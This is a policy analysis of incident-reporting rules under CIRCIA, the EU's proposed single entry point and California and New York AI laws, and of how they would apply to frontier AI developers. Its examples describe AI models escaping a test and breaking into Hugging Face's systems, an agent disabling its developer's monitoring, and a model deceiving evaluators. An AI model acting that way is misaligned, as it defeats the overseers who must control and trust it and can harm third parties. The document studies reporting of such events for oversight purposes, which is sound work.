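An average of 72 reports a day seems manageable for a national agency with decent software, but a surge is a greater danger. CISA would treat access through a tampered software update as reportable even if no data appeared to be missing. Nearly 18,000 SolarWinds customers received such an update. Some were abroad or would not be covered entities, and the attackers may not have used the access everywhere. But if all of them had reported, CISA would have received about eight months' worth of reports within days of the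 discovery, when its analysts were busiest. Most reports would have described the same update. Together they would have shown how far the attack had spread, but CISA would have needed software to read most of them.

Vague wording makes the problem worse. A company that can't tell whether its incident was "substantial" has a reason to report it, and CISA encourages unsure companies to report or call. Clearer thresholds would probably cut the number of trivial reports more than dropping the size test would, because a large company's incident is no less important than a small one's. At the town halls, CISA repeatedly asked critics for specific language and objective criteria but did not commit to any change. Fein and his coauthors expect no substantial change to the requirements overall.

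### AI developers under CIRCIA

Most large AI developers would probably be covered entities, although none of the sector tests is specific to them. They fit in the information technology sector, where CISA counts 557,000 organizations. A developer with $500 million in revenue, California's threshold for a large developer, would be well above the small-business limit for a software company.

A smaller developer could be covered by other tests. One applies to any company that knowingly supplies information technology to the federal government, so a developer that sells a federal agency access to a chatbot might be covered. Another applies to companies that sell or maintain software with direct or privileged access to computing resources, which could include a coding agent that runs commands on a customer's machine. A start-up that had trained a frontier model but had few employees and no product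 might still meet none of the tests.

Being covered would not mean reporting most AI incidents, because CIRCIA asks whether someone compromised an information system:

| Event | Would the developer have to report to CISA? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders copy a model's weights | Almost certainly | A meaningful theft of data is a substantial loss of confidentiality |
| Intruders enter through the developer's cloud provider and take nothing | Yes | Access through a supplier has no minimum severity |
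| A model escapes from a test and breaks into another company | Probably not, though the other company might | The duty falls on the organization that suffers the impact |
| An internal agent switches off the developer's monitoring | Unclear | It depends on whether the agent acted "without lawful authority" and how much damage it did |
| A model gives a user instructions for making a pathogen | No | Nobody compromised a system |
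| A model deceives its evaluators during a test | No | Nobody compromised a system |

Weight theft is the one important AI event that CIRCIA would cover well. If the rule were in force with its proposed definition, the developer in the earlier example of stolen weights would have to report the theft to CISA within 72 hours, even though neither California's nor New York's AI law would require a report.

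If Hugging Face had been a covered entity and the hack of its systems had done substantial damage, the company would have had to report it to CISA as the victim. OpenAI would probably not have had to report anything. CISA would then have received a description of the break-in, but no explanation from OpenAI of why its models had attempted it or whether they might do so again.

OpenAI might also have cited the exclusion for good-faith testing, since it had authorized the test on its own systems. CISA applies that exclusion when a service provider tests its own systems and accidentally disrupts its customers. But Hugging Face owned the servers that the models broke into, and it had not asked anyone to test them. An AI rule should state that consent to a test covers only the systems of the party that gave it.

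### What should count as an AI incident

CISA can ignore near misses because cyberattacks do damage thousands of times a year, and future targets can learn from each attack. Serious harm from frontier models is much rarer, so an AI agency that received reports only of harm would have little to learn from, and some reports might come too late to help prevent a catastrophe.

It could also handle near misses easily. Reporting all of the 80-odd incidents that California alleges at OpenAI would have produced only slightly more reports than CISA expects to receive in an average day. An official could read each report in full and call the company with questions. The argument that low-value reports would swamp the recipient is weak when so few companies would have to report.

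Published AI proposals offer three main kinds of trigger, and each fails in a different place.

Harm is the easiest trigger to recognize. Companies rarely have to guess whether someone has died or been injured, although they may argue about whether the model caused the harm. But the state laws, which mostly use this trigger, don't cover stolen weights or, under California's interpretation, the Hugging Face hack.

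A near-miss trigger, like the one in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, would cover both of those events. New York's original RAISE Act went further and covered events that only suggested a danger. That wording has the same weakness as "substantial" in CISA's rule, because two honest engineers could read the same logs and disagree about whether an event qualifies.

The fourth impact in CISA's rule is a better model. It asks only whether someone got in through a supplier, and it leaves the severity for CISA to assess after the report arrives. An AI rule could use similar tests that a developer can check against its records:

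- someone has copied or altered a frontier model's weights without authorization;
- a model has reached a network, account or computer that its developer had closed to it;
- a model has disabled or evaded the monitoring that its developer relies on.

The Canary Institute's reading of "loss of control", which covers any escape from a test environment, follows the same approach. These criteria would make some trivial episodes reportable, such as an agent opening a blocked website and doing nothing there. Because so few developers would have to report, the extra reports would be a small burden. A rule could also let developers group repeated minor episodes of one kind into a single report.

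CISA refused to list attack techniques, but the state AI laws make deception a separate category. Under those laws, a model that gets around its controls by lying may be reportable while one that uses a software flaw may not be. The Hugging Face hack seems to have fallen outside the laws for this reason. A definition based on what the model reached or disabled would treat both cases the same way and would also cover methods nobody has thought of yet.

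Reporting dangerous behavior seen in tests would give the earliest warning. Representative Moran's bill moves toward this by covering dangerous capabilities. If one developer's model can help an amateur make a pathogen, a rival's next model may be able to as well, and officials would benefit from knowing before either is on sale. But developers run tests to find such behavior, so a duty to report every bad result within days would produce the most reports from the companies that test most thoroughly, and might persuade others to test less.

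An AI rule could keep a testing exclusion, as CIRCIA and the state laws do, for behavior that a test was meant to produce and that stayed inside the test. If the model got out, the ordinary deadline would apply. Dangerous capabilities found in testing could go into summaries like those California requires from large developers every three months. Those summaries cover risks from internal use, so a legislature would need to widen them. It could also require notice before a planned release if testing showed the release would be unsafe, because three months would be too long to wait.

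### A staged deadline for AI reports

Reasonable belief is the best of the published triggers for the deadline, because New York's trigger rewards slow decisions and California's is ambiguous. An AI rule could also use CISA's explanation of the test. A developer should have to report once it reasonably believes its model was involved, even if it can't yet say whether the cause was a user's instructions, a software fault or the model's own behavior.

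The deadline would have to come with a monitoring duty like the one OpenAI proposed to California, because a deadline that starts when the developer believes an incident has occurred doesn't help if the developer isn't watching for incidents.

Deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice depend on the kind of harm, so a company has to classify an incident before it knows when the report is due. If a model contributes to a hospital power failure and a patient dies, the provider might have two days or ten, and a cautious provider would have to assume two. The June draft of the federal bill gave 15 days for every incident, which is simple but too slow to warn a company while an escaped model is still attacking it. A single short deadline for a brief first report, with the details to follow, avoids both problems.

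The published rules and proposals already contain the parts of such a schedule:

- Within 24 hours, the developer tells law enforcement or another appropriate authority about any imminent risk of death or serious injury, as in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act.
- Within 72 hours, it files a short first report, as in CIRCIA and the FRONTIER Act.
- It corrects that report promptly when important facts change, as in CIRCIA, and sends an update at least every four weeks, as in the EU Code.
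- It sends a final report on the causes, which the EU Code requires within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

Under this schedule, OpenAI's first report on the Hugging Face hack would have been due by 19 July 2026, the same deadline as under the FRONTIER Act, and its first regular update by 16 August. Three days should have been enough to say which models were involved, whether they were still running and which other companies they might have reached, though it might not have been enough to work out how the models escaped.

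A company whose model weights are stolen may never be able to call the incident resolved. Its final report should therefore be due on a fixed date, perhaps six months after the first, rather than when the incident is resolved. The company should also have a continuing duty to report any sign that someone is using the stolen copy.

The first report should also require less information than CISA's does. An agency could warn others if it knew the basic facts about the event, whether the danger is continuing and who else may be affected. California's and the FRONTIER Act's lists of required contents are already short, but neither specifically includes continuing danger or other possible victims. A full account of how a model defeated its controls can wait for a supplemental report. The town-hall participants' worry about a central store of unrepaired weaknesses also applies here, because such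 an account could help someone else's model do the same thing before developers had fixed the flaw.

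## When one report can satisfy several agencies

CIRCIA would let a company skip its report to CISA if it already has to send another federal agency much the same information just as quickly. The proposed rule did not name any reporting regime that qualified, and CISA does not appear to have since signed the agreement with another agency that the exception requires. The European Union is considering a single portal that would pass each report to the authorities that need it. Congress could give frontier developers a simpler system than either, because it has not yet created federal AI duties that would need reconciling.

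### Five conditions

The exception, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022), can apply to incident reports, ransom payment reports and later updates. CISA reads it as having five conditions, and a company that misses any one of them must report to CISA as usual:

- A law, regulation or contract obliges the company to report to the other federal agency. A voluntary report does not count.
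- The other report has to contain substantially similar information.
- The report has to reach CISA in a substantially similar time.
- CISA and the other agency have signed a CIRCIA Agreement.
- The two agencies have a working way to pass reports along on time.

CISA would judge a report's content by whether the information is "functionally equivalent", meaning that it gives the same insights and allows the same analysis, even if the layout differs. CISA does not plan to define the test further in the final rule, so companies would have to wait for its decision on each reporting regime.

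CISA is stricter about time. The statute says that agencies must share reports quickly enough to meet CIRCIA's own deadlines, so CISA concluded that it must have the report within 72 hours of when the company reasonably believes a covered incident has occurred, even though four days might ordinarily count as "substantially similar" to three. The other agency's deadline and its forwarding time both have to fit into those 72 hours. In CISA's example, a rule that gives companies 36 hours to report would qualify, because it leaves the other agency 36 hours to forward the report. A rule that gives companies 72 hours would qualify only if CISA received each report the moment it was filed.

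The cyber council recommended 72 hours as the common deadline, and the credit union regulator already uses it. The regulator's rule is probably the closest existing match to CIRCIA, since the trigger is the same too, but the regulator would need an instant link to CISA for the rule to qualify for the exception. A 48-hour deadline would fit the exception better because the agency could then take a full day to forward the report. The rule also doesn't require credit unions to report ransom payments, so one that paid a ransom would still have to tell CISA itself.

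The 72-hour limit in the contractor rules that Starks describes creates the same problem. Contractors would also report to a contact at each agency, so CISA might need many agreements and links. The Department of Energy's one-hour deadline leaves plenty of time for forwarding, but a report written within an hour may contain too little about how the attackers got in to replace a CIRCIA report.

The event that triggers the deadline also matters. CISA notes that a rule requiring a report within 24 hours of *confirming* an incident could be much slower than CIRCIA, because confirmation may come days or weeks after the reasonable belief that triggers CIRCIA's deadline.

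The statute requires supplemental reports "promptly," which CISA interprets as within 24 hours. A company may skip sending these reports to CISA only if the CIRCIA Agreement specifically covers them. Otherwise, it could be excused from the first report but still have to send CISA every update.

CISA would list all its agreements on a public website, and each company would have to confirm that an agreement covered both the company and its report. CISA could reconsider an agreement whenever the other agency changed its rule, and could end one at any time if its terms allowed. A company under attack might well decide that sending CISA a duplicate report is safer than asking its lawyers whether it can rely on the exception.

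### Testing the exception on the SEC and HIPAA rules

At CISA's town halls in June 2026, participants asked for CIRCIA to fit better with the SEC's disclosure rules and with HIPAA, Fein and colleagues report. Neither regime comes close to qualifying:

| Condition | SEC filing on a material incident | HIPAA report to HHS |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to report to a federal agency | Met | Met |
| Similar information | Probably fails: investors need the effect on the business, not the attackers' methods | Probably fails: the report is mainly about patients' records |
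| Similar time | Fails: four business days after the company decides the incident is material | Fails: up to 60 days after discovery, and once a year for smaller breaches |
| CIRCIA Agreement | None known | None known |
| Way of sharing | Easy, because the filing is public | No CIRCIA link known |

The exception depends on how soon the law *requires* the other report. The hospital chain in the earlier example would therefore still have to report to CISA even if it voluntarily told HHS everything on the first day.

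Changing the deadlines would not be simple. If the SEC required a filing within two days of a suspected attack, investors would get many alarming notices about incidents that turned out to be minor. HHS has more flexibility because it could ask for a short early report without changing the deadline for letters to patients. But HHS would then be running a second cyber reporting system mainly so that hospitals could avoid using CISA's.

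CISA has shown some interest in a solution. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* lists the questions CISA put to the public in February 2026, including how it could find another agency's reporting duty "substantially similar". At the town halls, CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but did not commit to revisiting the standard. Fein and his coauthors think significant harmonization could be limited. CISA said in 2024 that it would try to finish agreements before the rule took effect, so some could still appear with the final rule.

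The proposed rule would excuse federal agencies outright from reporting an incident under CIRCIA if an older statute already requires them to report it to CISA. This is the easy case, because CISA would receive both reports and does not have to negotiate with another agency.

### Recognition in one direction

The exception can excuse a company only from reporting to CISA. A savings clause, 6 U.S.C. 681b(h), preserves every other federal agency's authority over cybersecurity, so a report to CISA does not by itself satisfy another agency's reporting requirement.

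Another government body can choose to accept a company's report to CISA in place of its own. The U.S. Code generally bans using a company's CISA report to regulate that company, but it exempts any body that expressly lets companies meet its reporting duty by reporting to CISA. A company would therefore file one fewer report but lose some protection, and some companies would prefer to file separately. The option would not work for the SEC, because investors need a public report and reports to CISA are confidential.

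### Why sharing does not release the company

CIRCIA gives other agencies 24 hours to forward the cyber incident reports they receive to CISA, and gives CISA 24 hours to share the reports it receives with the agencies responsible for each sector and any others the president or a designee selects. Neither duty changes what a company must report. HHS is the lead federal agency for the health sector, so it would have the hospital chain's CISA report within a day of CISA receiving it, but the chain would still have to send HHS a HIPAA report weeks later. Similarly, if a credit union reported to its regulator at hour 72 and the regulator forwarded the report to CISA at hour 96, the regulator would have met its deadline. Without a CIRCIA Agreement, however, the credit union would have violated CIRCIA by not reporting to CISA itself.

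CISA considered exempting companies that already reported to another agency, but nearly all of those agencies' rules are outside its authority. It could not control which incidents the rules covered or what the reports contained, and a regulator could change either without asking CISA. A CIRCIA Agreement addresses this by requiring CISA to check the other agency's rule before it excuses companies from filing a separate CIRCIA report.

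The sharing duty is still valuable to the government. It covers reports from any organization, so CISA would learn of attacks on companies too small for its own rule if they had to report elsewhere. Under the U.S. Code, CISA must also follow the confidentiality rules of the agency that first received the report where those are stricter, which removes one excuse for not sharing. But CISA may receive several reports of the same attack at different times, and it will need to match them to avoid counting the attack more than once.

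### The EU's single entry point

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run it. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* sums up the idea as "report once, share many" and lists the six laws it would cover:

- the NIS2 Directive, on the cybersecurity of essential and important services;
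- the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on personal data;
- the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), on financial companies;
- the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, on the resilience of essential services;
- the eIDAS Regulation, on electronic identification and signatures;
- the Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of digital products.

The AI Act is not on the list, so a developer whose model had stolen personal data might use the portal for its GDPR report but would have to report separately to the AI Office.

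The portal would change where companies send reports but leave most of the law behind those reports unchanged. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that NIS2's triggers, required contents and deadlines would all stay the same. ENISA would act as a technical service provider and forward each notification to the national authorities that NIS2 already names. It would not decide whether an incident was reportable or what should happen next.

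"Report once" therefore slightly overstates what the portal would do. At present, a French hospital hit by ransomware may have to send the national cybersecurity authorities an early warning within 24 hours under NIS2 and the data protection authority a notice within 72 hours under the GDPR. With the portal, it could use one website for both, but it might still have to submit twice because it might not have the information for the GDPR notice by the 24-hour deadline.

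Several member states reject the proposed ENISA-run entry point because they consider it complex and fear it would put information systems and national security at risk, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. A single store of reports on unrepaired weaknesses across the EU would be an attractive target for attackers. The Commission has tried to reassure governments with a plan that would preserve companies' direct ties with national regulators and give member states a formal role in design and oversight (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU Commission sets out details for single-entry cyber incident reporting platform*).

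CENTR, an association of Europe's national internet domain registries, doubts that many companies need the portal. It points out that EU law mostly assigns supervision to the country where a company is established, so one country usually oversees a company's reports even if it operates in several. CENTR thinks the portal would mainly benefit a few companies based outside the EU. This is a good argument against a portal meant to save companies from reporting to many countries. It is less persuasive when the overlap is within one country, where a bank may have to report the same attack to a financial supervisor and a data protection authority. But a national portal could also handle that overlap, without a central EU store.

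The entry point is not yet law, and the final version may be much weaker. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden circulated a joint paper on the subject in March 2026. The Council of the EU, which represents member governments, recorded it as *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). Four of the six were among more than a dozen states that backed a compromise from Cyprus, which then chaired the Council. Under the compromise, ENISA would instead run an information point on incident reporting. Judging by its name, this service would tell companies where to report but would not take the reports.

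The Council of the EU agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). It is unclear whether that position keeps the Cypriot compromise. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that the proposal was heading into trilogues, the talks in which the Council, the European Parliament and the Commission settle a final text.

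### Three designs for AI reports

A federal AI scheme could follow CIRCIA and have agencies recognize each other's reports. It could follow the EU and build a portal that forwards reports to agencies with separate powers. Or it could name one agency whose acceptance of a report satisfies every federal duty to report the incident to the government.

The earlier example of stolen weights shows how these differ. Suppose CIRCIA's rule and the July version of the FRONTIER Act are both in force, and on 1 February 2027 a developer discovers that intruders have copied its best model. The developer would have to send one report to CISA and another to the Commerce Department's new Under Secretary, both by 4 February.

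Mutual recognition would probably not help, even though the FRONTIER Act's deadline and trigger are almost identical to CIRCIA's. Because the deadlines match, Commerce would have to send the report to CISA instantly. The bill's short list of what a report must contain also omits the technical details of the attack that CISA wants. The Under Secretary could require those details by regulation, and the two agencies could then negotiate an agreement, but past experience with cyber reporting gives little reason to expect that to happen quickly.

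**A forwarding portal** would let the developer answer both agencies' questions on one form, which would save time in the first three days of a crisis. But each agency would keep its own definitions and could still call the developer with follow-up questions, and somebody would have to update the form whenever either agency changed its rule. A portal makes most sense where a government has many existing reporting duties that it cannot easily merge, as the EU does.

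**One deciding agency** would take a single report and send a copy to CISA. The AI statute would need a provision that this report also satisfies CIRCIA. Otherwise the developer, like the credit union, would still be in breach even though CISA had a copy of its report.

The third design suits frontier AI best, because there are so few companies and so few federal duties to replace. Its main danger is that one office may misread a report and no other agency will be able to notice. Automatically sending copies to other agencies reduces that danger. CIRCIA's 24-hour sharing duty applies only to cyber incidents, so an AI law would need its own. For example, CIRCIA would not require Commerce to tell anyone if a developer reported that a model had deceived its evaluators.

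Filings for investors and letters to people whose data was lost would remain separate under any of these designs, and state reporting requirements need their own solution.

### Which agency should receive the reports

The July FRONTIER Act names a new Under Secretary of Commerce as the recipient of AI incident reports, whereas the June draft named CAISI. CISA is the obvious alternative, and the FBI would be a plausible one for incidents involving crimes.

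| Candidate | Expertise | Staff | Legal powers | Handling of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Strong on intrusions, less suited to judging a model's behavior | National agency, but short of critical staff in September 2026 | Can demand information and issue subpoenas about unreported cyber incidents | Must meet at least the federal "moderate" security standard for CIRCIA reports |
| CAISI | Tests AI models | Would need people on call for urgent reports | Cannot compel incident reports | An AI law would need to set a standard |
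| Under Secretary for AI Security (proposed) | Would have to hire experts or borrow CAISI's | None yet, and no money in the July bill | Could penalize late reports and order extra assessments of the largest developers | Access only for staff with a specific need to know |
| FBI | Strong on criminal investigation | Already handles urgent cases nationwide | Can investigate crimes | Used to classified material |

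CISA's best argument is that it is already building a system to receive reports and can subpoena companies that don't respond. But that subpoena power covers only cyber incidents at covered entities, so most AI incidents would fall outside it. The agency is also busy. Geller (2026) reported in September, in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, that CISA was finalizing the CIRCIA rule while setting up a new structure for working with industry. Filling the vacancies should help, though there is no sign that the agency is hiring people to study AI models.

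CISA's experience in handling large numbers of reports is also less useful for AI incidents than it seems, because so few companies would report them. The harder task is judging, from a report of an agent that switched off its monitoring, whether other developers' models might do the same. People who test models are more likely to get that right.

CAISI has those people, but making it the formal recipient could damage its other work. When commenters suggested that CISA base its rule on a federal list of the most critical infrastructure, CISA refused, partly because the government compiles the list with the help of nominations and CISA feared that using it for regulation would discourage companies from cooperating. Developers might likewise share less with CAISI in voluntary testing if the same office received their mandatory reports and passed them to officials who could fine them.

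The FBI should hear about stolen model weights, since theft is a crime and the thieves may be foreign spies. It is a poor first recipient for reports of other AI incidents, because many involve no human criminal and fear of investigators already keeps some ransomware victims from reporting.

None of the candidates has an ideal standard for protecting secrets. Under the federal scheme, "moderate" systems are for information whose exposure would do serious harm, and "high" systems are for information whose exposure could do severe or catastrophic harm. A report that explains how intruders reached a frontier model's weights, or how a model defeated its controls, may belong in a "high" system. An AI law could require that standard from the start and keep the most sensitive technical details out of the copies sent to other agencies.

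On balance, the best of these options is a Commerce office that is separate from CAISI but can call on its experts, provided that Congress funds it. CISA should immediately get a copy of any report about an intrusion, whether by a person or a model, because the next victim may be a hospital or power company that CISA already knows how to warn. If Congress will not fund a new office, CISA would be the better choice, with CAISI's staff helping it read the reports.

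## State reporting laws under a federal duty

Choosing one federal office to receive AI incident reports would still leave a developer with duties to California, New York and Illinois. CIRCIA offers little guidance on this because it leaves state reporting laws almost untouched. Since 2005, members of Congress have repeatedly tried and failed to replace the states' data breach laws with a single national one. The California and New York AI laws instead provide that each state may accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own. That approach would work better if Congress adopted it nationally and guaranteed the states copies of the reports.

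### What CIRCIA does to state law

In its proposed rule, CISA concluded that most of the rule would not preempt state or local law. CIRCIA has no express preemption clause, and CISA does not claim that cyber incident reporting is a matter for the federal government alone. CISA knew of no state or local law that directly conflicts with the rule, but it invited comments from anyone who did.

Federal law can displace a state law even without an express preemption clause, either by regulating a field so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room or by conflicting with the state law, for example when a company can't obey both. A state deadline shorter than CIRCIA's would not create that kind of conflict, because a company could meet both.

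The hospital chain in the earlier example would therefore still owe the same state breach notices. No federal body is responsible for aligning those notices with CIRCIA, since the council's task covers only federal reporting requirements.

CIRCIA also covers some state and local bodies, such as large emergency services, as victims of attacks. They would have to report to CISA, but Congress barred CISA from enforcing the duty against them. CISA calls the requirement unenforceable and cites this as a reason the rule would have no substantial direct effect on the states.

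### Limits on how states may use a report

The exceptions to this hands-off approach concern the report itself. The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* bars states as well as federal agencies from using a company's CIRCIA report to regulate that company. It also exempts the report from state public-records laws and bars anyone from using it as evidence in a state court or before a state regulator.

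If CISA shared the hospital chain's report with a state health department, the department could not fine the chain based on that report, but it could act on the same facts in the chain's breach notice to the state. CISA argues that these limits benefit the states, because sharing reports with them would otherwise risk the confidentiality that CIRCIA promises. A state may also use the reports when writing general cybersecurity regulations.

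As with federal agencies, the ban on regulatory use does not apply to a state that expressly accepts CIRCIA reports in place of those its own law requires. But the ban on using reports as evidence has no such exception. Apparently, an attorney general in such a state could open a case because of a CIRCIA report but would have to prove it with other evidence.

It is unclear whether any state has accepted CIRCIA reports in this way. States have had little reason to hurry, since no company has to file one yet. The exception would best suit duties to notify a state office, such as an insurance regulator. A CIRCIA report could not replace letters to residents, because CISA keeps the reports confidential and many covered incidents involve no personal data. To get the reports reliably, a state would probably have to ask companies for copies, since CIRCIA requires sharing only between federal agencies.

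### Why Congress has not replaced the state breach laws

California's breach law, the first in the country, took effect in 2003. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate customers. It initially wrote only to Californians, because no other state required it to write to anyone. Other states soon passed their own laws, and members of Congress began introducing national bills. These four were among the main ones:

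- The Personal Data Privacy and Security Act, which Senator Patrick Leahy first introduced in 2005. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved versions of it in several Congresses, but the full Senate never voted on it.
- The Data Accountability and Trust Act, which the House passed in December 2009. The Senate did not take it up.
- The Data Security and Breach Notification Act of 2015, which the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved that April. It never reached a floor vote.
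- The Data Security Act of 2015, a rival bill that the House Financial Services Committee approved in December. It never reached a floor vote either.

The most persistent dispute was over preemption. Businesses wanted a federal standard that states could not exceed, because a federal minimum would have added one more law to the dozens they already followed. Consumer groups and state officials objected to any such limit that was weaker than existing state protections. In July 2015, 47 state attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders asking them not to preempt the state laws.

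Differences over when companies had to notify people made this dispute harder to settle. The Energy and Commerce bill would have excused a company from writing to customers if there was no reasonable risk of identity theft, fraud or other economic harm. Some states required notice whenever a thief acquired certain kinds of data, whether or not anyone was likely to lose money. As a ceiling on state requirements, the bill would have ended some notices that residents were entitled to receive.

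Industries also disagreed with each other. The Financial Services bill would have applied bank-style security standards to other businesses, and retailers opposed it. Because two committees backed different bills, neither bill had a clear path to the House floor.

The case for a national breach notification law weakened as states passed their own. In 2005, a federal law would have given most Americans a new right to be told when their data was breached. After Alabama passed the fiftieth state law in 2018, the main benefit a federal law could add was uniformity, which mattered far more to companies than to the people whose data they held. The leading federal privacy bill in 2022, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, would have left state breach notification laws in force. It still failed, partly because Californians objected to its preemption of other state privacy rules.

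Congress could still try again. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, a report on harmonizing regulation, lists a single statutory framework for incident reporting as one way to deal with inconsistent cyber rules. But the framework would have to settle what happens to state law, the question that stalled the breach bills. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have already split over it, even though there are only three state AI laws to displace.

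### How California could accept a federal standard

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's incident-reporting duty. The federal text has to meet two conditions:

- Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter.
- Its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

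It does not have to require any report to California.

A developer can use a designated federal standard to meet the state duty only if it declares this intent to Cal OES. California then treats the developer as complying with the state duty to the extent that it meets the federal standard. The developer can withdraw its declaration. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal text stops meeting the conditions.

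A developer that makes the declaration and then breaches the federal standard also violates SB 53. Suppose that California has designated a federal law with a 72-hour deadline, and that a large developer that has made the declaration reports a fatal loss of control to the federal government six days after discovering it. The developer has broken both laws, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million on top of any federal penalty. Without the declaration, it would have missed only the federal deadline and would still have nine days to report to California. Because the declaration saves the developer only one short report to California, a cautious company might prefer to file with both governments.

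The White House's minimum standards for internal controls, due in January 2027, will be part of a voluntary program. Because guidance documents can be designated, Cal OES might be able to designate these standards if they included a strong enough reporting requirement. A developer that chose to comply through them could then face a California penalty for ignoring guidance that the federal government had no power to enforce.

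The declaration covers only incident reports. Large developers would still have to send Cal OES their regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, because that duty is in a different section of the law.

### New York's version

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the January bill to amend the RAISE Act, contains nearly the same clause. Cooley confirms that the signed amendments include it and describes it as mirroring California's approach. Unlike California's law, New York's requires a developer that uses the federal route to send the state a copy of each federal incident report when it sends the original.

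New York's new office can also require further information by rule, including information about what happened after an incident. Cal OES has no similar rulemaking power, so the two states' reporting requirements could diverge without a vote in either legislature.

The governor's memo described New York's deadline as 72 hours from the developer's determination that an incident had occurred, which would let a developer delay its report by deciding slowly. The bill's text adds a second trigger, learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The more sensible reading is that the earlier trigger counts, although a developer could argue that the word "or" between the two lets it choose the later one. If the earlier one counts, the New York report in the example of the model that injures someone on 1 March would be due by 13 March at the latest, instead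 of 23 March.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the same trigger. Its reporting duty would probably have qualified in both states, since it covers the same four kinds of incident without always requiring an injury, and its deadline is at least as short. The bill's sponsors could therefore have spared developers most duplicate reports to California and New York without barring state reporting duties. The June draft would have been less likely to qualify, because it left out deception and its 15-day deadline is five times as long as New York's. CIRCIA would almost certainly not qualify, because it covers compromised computer systems and has no category for a model that deceives its developer.

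In May 2026, Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which links to the state's AI reporting portal, listed no designated federal standard. Congress has not passed a reporting law that could become one. The clauses also don't reduce duplication among states, because they apply only to federal standards. California can't use its clause to accept a report made to New York, even though both states define the incident in the same words. If the states amended their laws to accept each other's reports, developers could file once without waiting for Congress.

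### The case for a ceiling

The Trump administration favors a federal standard that state laws can't exceed. A December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the California and New York laws could become targets. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that the order would create a litigation task force and that it named Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law as a problem. The order can't repeal state laws, and Cooley's lawyers noted in March 2026 that the California and New York laws would remain in force until Congress or the courts acted.

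A ceiling would help most during the first days of an incident, when the people trying to contain an escaped model would have only one definition to apply, one deadline to meet and one office to answer. A ceiling would also limit how many governments hold a description of how the model got past its controls. Frontier models operate across state lines, and a specialized federal office should be better at interpreting the reports than a state disaster agency or a financial regulator. California has accepted similar reasoning within its own borders, since SB 53 overrides new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

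But a ceiling makes everyone depend on the federal duty. If CIRCIA had displaced the state breach laws when President Biden signed it, companies would have gone more than four years without a duty to report breaches under either those laws or CIRCIA. The July FRONTIER Act risked a shorter gap of up to 180 days. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal office starts accepting reports.

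A weak definition would be harder to fix. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law is too difficult to update to serve as the national rule, and that federal agencies should be able to start setting formal standards. The text of SB 53 supports the first point, because it requires a state agency to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident. If that definition had been the national ceiling, the Hugging Face hack would probably have gone unreported everywhere, and California could not have widened the definition in response.

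### The case for a floor

A federal floor protects against a late or weak federal duty, because state duties continue until the federal one takes effect and states can require more than it does. Governor Hochul made a version of this argument when she signed the RAISE Act, saying that New York was acting while the federal government lagged behind.

The history of breach laws supports her. People outside California learned of the ChoicePoint breach largely because California alone had passed a breach notification law. In AI, a California investigation produced the allegation of more than 80 incidents at OpenAI. A state that can investigate and change its law is a useful check on a federal office that misses something or is reluctant to investigate.

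The drawback is duplication. A loss of control that injured someone would require reports to the federal office and three states, and officials from all four could call with questions. This is tolerable now because the state reports are short and their definitions match. It would be much less tolerable if 20 states had reporting laws and each had amended its definitions after a different scandal. State breach notification laws grew this way, from one state to all 50 in about 15 years.

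### The case for recognition

State recognition offers most of the convenience of a ceiling while keeping state law available. A state can refuse to designate a weak federal standard, and if the federal duty is late, the state has nothing to designate and its own duty continues. The requirement to revoke a designation also gives developers a reason to defend a strong federal rule, since weakening it would bring back the separate state reports.

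The main weakness of this arrangement is that each state decides for itself whether to accept a federal standard. Cal OES and the New York office may designate one, but neither has to, and they could reach different conclusions about the same federal law. If California widened its definition, as the state recommended in November, a federal standard that had been equivalent might no longer be. California could also lose information, because its clause doesn't guarantee the state copies of federal reports. The annual summary that SB 53 requires covers only incidents Cal OES has reviewed, so it would miss any incident that a developer reported only to the federal government.

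| Test | Federal ceiling | Federal floor | State recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on an incident that federal law and all three state laws cover | One | Four | One original if every state recognizes it, plus any copies |
| State information | Lost unless the federal office shares it | Kept | Kept in New York through copies; at risk in California |
| Federal duty is delayed | No duty at all if the state laws end first | State duties continue | State duties continue |
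| Federal duty is weak | States cannot require more | States can require more | States can refuse or revoke recognition |

### Recognition written into federal law

Congress could remove much of the uncertainty by barring states, in the federal statute, from demanding a separate initial report of an incident that a developer has already reported to the federal office. The federal office would have to send a copy of the report immediately to every state with a reporting law, leaving out the most sensitive technical details. States could still require reports of events that the federal definition doesn't cover.

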